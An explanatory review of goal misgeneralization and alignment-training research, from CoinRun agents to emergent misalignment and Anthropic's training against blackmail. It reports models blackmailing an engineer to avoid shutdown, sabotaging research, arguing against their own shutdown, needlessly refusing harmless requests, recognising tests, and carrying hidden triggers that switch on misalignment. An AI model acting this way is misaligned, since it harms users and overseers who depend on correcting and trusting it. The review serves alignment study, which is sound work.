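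CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent has to learn skills that work in levels it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

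In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

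The original agent did pick up many of the moved coins, but mostly because they were in its way. Shah and colleagues' version earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard agent with a script that only moved and jumped to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and the script in 55.5%. The agent could have done better simply because it was better at staying alive.

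The agent therefore seems to have learned a unified concept, but not the intended one. One short rule describes what it does across thousands of unfamiliar levels.

The results from Langosco and colleagues' other games are less clear. In their maze game, they gradually enlarged the area around the top right corner where the cheese could appear in training. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner first loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

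In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young found that their own maze agents generalized more by shape than by colour. Trainers evidently cannot assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and it earned rewards only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

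A learned goal can also be only partly wrong. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

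### Attempts at repair

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their proprietary method, ACE, compared images from 50 new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, one matching "go right" and the other "get the coin". A person could then look at one picture for each hypothesis and pick the correct one. After more training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. The method needs levels where the two goals call for different behavior, and trainers may not have any before they release a model.

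In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to find the missing situations. They paused an agent's training on the cheese mazes two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its routes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two routes, and used its choices to create a new reward.

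The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. It then found misplaced cheese more often than an ordinary agent for seven of the cheese-area sizes tested, and did about as well for three others. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in a single square during training, because the new reward penalized going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and the cheese was never elsewhere in those mazes.

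Another approach changes how much rare situations count. Suppose the coin is at the right end in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs right averages up to 9.9 out of a possible 10, so training that maximizes average reward does little to correct it. An agent's *regret* in a level is the highest reward possible there minus the reward it earned. This agent's regret can be the full 10 in the one level where the coin is elsewhere, so minimizing its worst regret requires improving its behavior in that level.

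*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In its gridworld experiments, agents trained on a random mixture of levels learned wrong goals. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find a policy that minimized the worst expected regret.

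All three methods use situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. None is designed to unify the agent's knowledge, and doing so would not help an agent that already applies a single wrong rule everywhere.

### A needless question

Shah and colleagues also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknown variables, such as q + f. The computer asked for the value of each variable and then gave the answer. The researchers did not retrain Gopher, so it had to pick up the task from the examples and a short description.

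They then tried expressions with between zero and three unknowns. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, but it asked a question even when nothing was unknown. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user supplied the 6. According to the prompt, the computer gives the value once all the variables are known.

Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But Gopher might simply have copied a procedure without its purpose, like a pupil who crosses out the repeated number in every equation. The number of questions gives some evidence about this:

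| Unknowns in the expression | Questions if it copied the examples exactly | Questions if it asked only for what it needed | What Gopher typically did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour fits two rules: always begin with a question, and after that ask only about what is still unknown. The second rule reflects the purpose of the task, while the first looks like a habit from the examples, which all began with a question. Gopher did not copy the examples exactly, because it stopped after one question when there was one unknown. It also did not seem to be aiming for extra questions, since it asked none when there were one, two or three unknowns.

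Gopher is therefore closer to the learner with fragmented, mostly intended procedures than to the CoinRun agent. The case still meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which is based on behaviour and was not meant to distinguish a wrong goal from a leftover habit.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o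 gave none. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

In a control experiment, the assistant wrote insecure code, but users had asked for it for teaching purposes, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. If training had only added a separate procedure for writing insecure code, the reason for the request should not have affected the model's answers on other subjects. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code.

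Other researchers have found emergent misalignment in many settings. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields.

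Training examples need not be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found some emergent misalignment in models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but not in models trained to express popular ones.

Emergent misalignment is an awkward example of goal misgeneralization because the trainers deliberately rewarded bad behaviour. It counts only if the intended goal was to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. Most of the models also answer most questions acceptably, so they hardly pursue a wrong goal as competently as the CoinRun agent does. Even so, the experiments show how training on one narrow kind of case can change behaviour in many others.

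### The features involved

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers. They then *steered* the model with each feature by adding its pattern of activity to the model's own or subtracting it. Ten features had especially strong effects. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever subject the bad training had covered.

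This suggests a unified mechanism, by the logic of the ablation test. References to a persona, such as a "bad boy" character, also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

A single feature probably doesn't explain the whole effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features that had become less active in the misaligned models, and restoring some of them brought back good behaviour. However, suppressing many of the most effective ones in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. Losing the helpful assistant persona and gaining a toxic one may therefore be partly separate changes.

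In their four models, Vetter and colleagues found that features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules became more active, while those linked to refusals and the assistant's identity became less active. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more often than fine-tuning did. In the three other models, adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different kind of misalignment (grandiose declarations of power, rigid views on gender, and calls for mass mobilization), which looks more like several related characters than one.

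They also traced the harmful features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The cause could be the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment using chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site, which is some evidence that the format is the cause. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones. Models may be generalizing a lesson about how to answer people rather than an interest in evil.

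### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could fit the insecure-code examples in at least two ways: by behaving badly everywhere, or by behaving badly when writing code and well otherwise. The second, narrow solution is defined by cases, like quus, so the model has to distinguish coding from other tasks. Training doesn't reward learning this distinction, because every example involves code.

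Pretraining may also have supplied most of what a model needs to learn the broad solution. Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared even in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than an example to imitate. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training only has to strengthen a representation the model already has.

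In work published in 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly. The broad solution was more efficient, fitting the training data well with a smaller change to the model, and more stable when they disturbed the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions that training might reach by another path. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no meaningful example of a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but did much less harm elsewhere. They tried only one model and one dataset this way, so other methods might succeed.

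Tan and colleagues offer a related explanation of the teaching control. If the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, the examples are less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change globally. They tested this by putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removing it after training. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but showed much less misalignment on other subjects. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour did not reduce this wider misalignment.

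Trainers can also make the broad solution fit the data badly, by adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual open questions, either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template:

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
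|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The added conversations taught the models when to misbehave and had a much smaller effect on whether they misbehaved at all. In the table of four learners, the models moved from the unified row to the fragmented row but stayed in the unintended column. This may be worse for testers, because a broadly misaligned model at least fails ordinary tests.

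The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control's examples became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose, which makes that control less reassuring than it first seemed.

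### One goal or many habits

These cases support two opposing views of goal misgeneralization. One is that the models have coherent but wrong goals, so fragmentation doesn't explain their behaviour. The other is that the behaviour comes from separate habits and observers mistakenly see a goal in it. The table lists the cell that seems to fit each case best and the main reason to doubt that classification.

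| Case | Best-fitting cell | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Unified, unintended | Running right may be a habit and not a goal |
| Keys and chests | Unified, unintended | Chasing pictures of keys looks like a reflex |
| Gopher's needless question | Fragmented, mostly intended | The behaviour also fits one odd goal |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code only | Unified, unintended | Misalignment varies greatly between questions |
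| Insecure code mixed with good examples | Fragmented, unintended | One concept may lie behind the separate triggers |

Only a system built around a single goal is free of such doubts. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

where "night" is 1 for a flight at night and 0 otherwise. The assistant searches for values of a, b and c that explain Alice's past choices. Her true values are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. In the past she twice paid more, or flew at night, to avoid a stop. The values 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, and an assistant that settled on them would look for expensive night flights. The assistant certainly has one wrong goal, because its design contains a place for exactly one. Neural networks have no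 such place, so researchers have to infer a goal from behaviour or internal activity.

The argument that models have coherent goals starts from how well a single goal predicts their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues applied their formal test to routes through a simple gridworld. When a route led reliably to where the goal had been in training, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-directed agent had produced it. It gave about 7% for a route that a policy had memorized and could not adapt to a new starting point. But the test covers only goals of the form "reach this square", and a set of habits that reliably led to one square would also pass.

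Brown and Young tested coherence in a larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 combinations, most of which it had never met. If an agent's preferences are coherent, one score s for each object should predict its choices:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

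Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents were therefore not behaving erratically outside training, even though nothing in training required this consistency. They also tended to stay attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second.

However, coherent scores rule out only chaotic choices, because separate habits could produce scores that are just as coherent. Suppose an agent tends to approach red things, which adds 1 point, and also tends to approach crosses, which adds 2. A red cross then scores 3, a blue cross 2 and a red ring 1, and these scores predict every choice. Yet the two attractions are independent, and a trainer could remove one without affecting the other.

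CoinRun provides some evidence for the sceptics. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values at the wall where the coin used to be, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall passable. An agent pursuing the states the critic rated highest should have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, which shows that one training run need not instil a single goal throughout a system. This does not make the actor's own behaviour fragmented, because the critic only guides training.

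Language models provide more varied evidence against coherent goals. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the harmful training examples in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. If the models had a stable goal of causing harm, the harmfulness of their answers should not depend on these factors.

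Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not an evil persona, because the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged close to zero in models that they simply instructed to be evil. But the correlation varied widely between these models. It was −0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B, about the same as after harmful fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B, so the comparison is weak evidence about personas in general.

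In another experiment, they identified the pattern of activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical-advice model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own pattern lowered the rate to 1.3%. This is evidence against the idea that all such models share a single form of misalignment. It does not show that either model is fragmented, since each could have a unified concept that differs from the other's.

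### Telling a goal from a habit

A direct way to tell a goal from a habit is to change the route an agent must take while keeping its supposed goal the same. If the only route to the right end of a CoinRun level began with a long walk to the left, an agent whose goal is to reach the right end should take it, while an agent with a habit of running right should get stuck. The maze agents already face a similar test, because the way to the top right corner often leads down or left for a while. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's, although the later study of the cheese mazes found that nearby cheese could draw such an agent away from the corner.

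For language models, the equivalent would be a long task in which causing harm requires different actions at different stages. Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from answers to single questions, which cannot show whether a model would choose actions that serve a goal.

Studies of whether a correction spreads have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove misalignment after training on insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the coding examples. The correction had spread widely, but not to the setting where the bad behaviour began. Quick repairs can also have trivial causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports one that happened almost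 at once and depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers.

The models with hidden triggers would allow a more decisive test. Researchers could suppress the toxic persona feature in a model trained on a mixture that includes both poisoned fish recipes and insecure code, then ask it questions about fishing trips and questions in a Python template. If both kinds of misalignment disappeared, the model would have one harmful concept with two triggers, and a trainer could reasonably try to remove the concept. If only one disappeared, the trainer would have to find and repair each habit separately.

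## Training on reasons compared with training on examples of behaviour

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that language models in fictional workplace scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Its Claude Opus 4 model did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of how it later trained this behaviour out of its models. The fuller version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compares training on good conduct alone with training on good conduct plus the reasons for it. This comparison is the closest counterpart in alignment training to Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's experiment, in which some children learned what the equals sign means and others learned a rule for one problem layout.

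### Good conduct with and without reasons

The researchers tested models on three *honeypots*, scenarios that offer an AI a tempting chance to misbehave. The AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

To train against this, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a goal for the AI and an unethical shortcut to it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the shortcut, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%.

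The researchers then regenerated the responses under extra instructions. The most effective set told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 learned only from the scenarios and the responses. These responses also avoided the shortcut, but discussed the ethics of the choice more. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

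The most efficient examples were the "difficult advice" data, in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, wants automated defences to affect more of the network without human approval. The model declines to recommend a number, discusses an earlier incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and says the people responsible for the grid should decide.

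| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same kind of data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the questions | 2% |
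| Advice, without the step that rewrote the answers | 19% |

The last two rows show the results when the researchers left out steps in producing the advice. Claude wrote each question, improved it, and drafted an answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the advice barely helped. The "reasons" in all these examples are explanations in the visible answer, because the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning the model does before answering.

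The 15% result resembles the result for the children who learned only a rule, but those children could solve the problems they had practised. Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in scenarios close to its training examples, so it had hardly learned the conduct. This may be because the examples were ordinary model responses, filtered for good behaviour, and they probably taught the model little because it already behaved well most of the time.

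Comparing the two datasets that reached 1% gives a better parallel to the classroom. The model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than the one trained on 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios. Both datasets contained ethical reasons, so the presence of reasons can't explain why one generalized further. The situations in which those reasons appeared probably mattered too.

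Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to use the newer methods. Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios close to the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

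### Good conduct that depends on the setting

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. The honeypots let the model act on its own, for example by sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the good conduct it had learned in chat did not carry over. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining data, including science fiction, had taught it to expect of an AI. More training of the same kind did not fix this. In a smaller model, a shortened version of Anthropic's alignment training reduced misbehaviour slightly and then stopped helping.

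In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. A name is a surface feature, so a model with a unified concept of good conduct should have acted the same way under any name.

Training on the constitution did not fully unify the model's values. Models trained on documents about it gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained after further training on answers that followed the constitution, and Opus 4.5 still had it. These models had evidently learned a description of Claude's character without fully applying it to themselves.

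Fragmentation also affects ordinary requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble training data in chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models learn to associate each behaviour with accidental features of its chunk. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. The researchers traced many such failures in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, to particular patterns in that data.

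To find these cases, Murray and colleagues built an automated search that keeps recombining features of the prompts that cause a chosen failure. When they searched for needless refusals, all the final prompts caused them in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. The newer alignment training may not explain this difference, because the search for needless computer code succeeded more often on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5 (32% against 15%), and the models also differ in many other ways.

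### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as right answers. They therefore tried to teach the constitution more directly, through blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that Claude wrote about it. Training on a large set of these documents that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

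Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. The correlation is weak evidence for this because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could separately improve both recall and behaviour.

Stories helped even though none were written specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues first used 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. They later added about 12,000 stories that narrate the thoughts of characters who set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

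A simpler change made chat-based safety training more useful. In reinforcement learning, the researchers kept users' harmful requests the same but added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request, along with more varied background instructions. The model improved faster on the honeypots when its training included these modified conversations. This fits the idea that the model had been using the absence of tools as a cue for when to behave well. But the background instructions changed too, so the improvement may not be due to the tools alone.

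The documents are meant to teach a model a whole character, so that the training examples need to show only part of it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this with models that choose ships for trading routes under an invented charter of seven rules. The models first read documents about all seven rules and then trained on examples that demonstrated five. They followed those five almost perfectly, but so did models that had never read about the charter. On the two rules that the examples left out, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

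Some of that improvement came from worked examples inside the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. This result counts against the strongest version of the conceptual reading, in which a good explanation can replace demonstrations.

### What later training does to the gains

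Developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues gave further training on harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned.

But that training rewarded the same kind of conduct, so it was an easy test. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if training encouraged it. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods work on larger ones.

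Further training can erode good behaviour even when the new data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to see things in terms of impermanence, partly to make the model less inclined to protect itself. One version was trained only on chat examples, and the other was trained on documents about impermanence before the chat examples. After more training on ordinary, unrelated questions, the first lost up to 88% of its improvement on tests of murder and data theft, and the second lost up to 39%. The documents seem to have made the behaviour more durable, though each figure comes from a single run.

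Examples that directly conflicted with the charter weakened its influence far more. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed it only 13% of the time, though it could still describe the charter and said that it preferred following rules to making money.

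Another experiment replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on choices where the two motives agreed. Models sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose profit anyway. Like the pupils who could recite a principle but not use it, these models had knowledge that did not control their behaviour. A developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the problem.

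### Reasons or better answers

The examples with reasons may have been better answers in other ways. When Claude rewrote its advice, it could change the recommendation, tone and amount of detail as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons therefore cannot show how much of the drop from 19% to 1% came from the reasons.

de la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate the reasons from the recommendations. They trained a small model on advice about food, clothing, pets and pest control that took animal suffering into account. One version of the data spelled out the ethical reasons. Another kept the practical recommendations but replaced those reasons with ordinary ones. The model trained on the ethical reasons expressed more concern for animals on 200 new questions. This is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters, though it has a weakness. The score measured expressed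 concern, so a model could raise it by imitating the language of the reasons without making better choices.

A simpler experiment shows how a reason can work without much understanding. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems in which every final answer appeared in a box, then asked it about other subjects. The first column of figures is an average over three random seeds:

| Sentence before each training answer | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
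|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A neutral remark about a larger set of problems | 62.5% |

The model tended to write the sentence about boxes and then do what it had just written. This may be useful, but it is more like following a reminder than understanding a principle. The neutral remark's effect is harder to explain, because the remark doesn't mention boxes but still produced about three-fifths of the improvement. Other neutral sentences helped less, with rates as low as 21.5%, and the researchers don't know why any of them helped.

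Training on reasons can also strengthen undesirable behaviour. In a third experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. In new scenarios, it did so most strongly when its training answers had explained why its continued operation mattered. If reasons help to unify what a model learns, they can do so whether or not the goal is intended.

The most direct comparison of rules with and without reasons found little difference. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the model gpt-oss-20b five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. One version of the rules gave no reason, another said the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived four of them from loyalty to America. The model given the American reason cited it when asked about its preferences, so it had learned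 the reason. After the researchers rewarded all three models for breaking the rule against harm, the models became about equally harmful and argued about equally often that the rule did not apply.

This seriously challenges the view that reasons make good conduct more robust, but the reason used in this experiment was odd. It was that causing harm would damage the world's trust in American AI, which does little to explain what counts as harm or why it matters to the victim. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version of the rules. They note that an earlier study by Chloe Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. A reason may help only if the model can use it to decide new cases, as a pupil can use the meaning of the equals sign to solve new problems.

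### Variety of training data

Perhaps the advice worked because it covered more kinds of situation. In small models, varied data can favour a general rule even if no example rules out the wrong one, as in Kawata and colleagues' copying task. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay from January 2026, applies a similar idea to alignment, using the analogy of teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs may recognize one with four, but could fail to recognize a wooden fork with two.

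The essay recommends training models on a wider variety of decisions and contexts. For example, developers could train a model on how to respond if a user argues that it should copy itself beyond its developer's control. The results with unused tools support varying the contexts. The results for Sonnet 4.5 are a reason for caution about varying the decisions, because training on scenarios close to the dangerous ones improved its conduct mainly in similar scenarios. The essay also warns that if training in good goals conflicts with the rest of a model's training, a capable model might conclude that those goals were never really its own.

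When Kutasov and colleagues kept the same range of dilemmas but did not rewrite the answers, the model's misbehaviour hardly fell. What the model learned to say about the dilemmas must therefore have mattered, not just their variety.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, across twelve subjects. Rewarding these traits improved the model on 44 of 53 evaluations. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked, whereas rewarding the traits had produced significant improvements on seven of them.

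A model rewarded for good traits only in conversations about health also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating at programming. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment. It also suggests that written reasons may not be necessary for good conduct to spread, because the model was rewarded for its own answers and had no example explanations to copy. But some of the rewarded traits involved being open about its reasoning, so explanation may still have played a part.

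### Expectations about AI characters

The stories and the effect of Claude's name suggest another explanation, which Kutasov and colleagues partly accept. A language model may treat a honeypot as fiction and do what it predicts an AI character would do. Training on stories about decent AIs would then change its predictions without teaching it to reason about ethics.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result from testing a version of this idea. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both models then received reasoning training but no safety training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests, in which the models talked to users or acted as agents, the two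 behaved about equally well overall. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

Blackmail was an exception. The model that had read about good AIs behaved better on that test, perhaps because the test is unusually like a story. Changed expectations could therefore explain much of Anthropic's success with fiction, yet do little to improve behaviour in ordinary work. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used documents about fictional dilemmas, whereas Anthropic's also described a detailed character for the model and were used before training it to behave as that character. Expectations also seem to explain less about the advice data, in which the model had to work through somebody else's problem.

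### Recognizing the test

A model could also score well because it has learned to spot honeypots. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its scenarios, so they could not have read about the scenarios in pretraining, but they might still have noticed that a situation looked artificial.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says that some of the alignment training his team did with OpenAI at least doubled how often a model showed awareness of being tested. Training on scenarios that resemble tests is a plausible cause, but the evidence from Claude is mixed. Anthropic used such scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 and not for Opus 4.5, yet *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* notes that the two models mentioned being in a test at similar rates.

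The difficult advice data is less likely to have taught a model to recognize honeypots, because it looks so different from them. Models trained on it also did better on the broader assessment, which makes it less plausible that they learned a simple trick. A trick is still possible, since that assessment was also a test.

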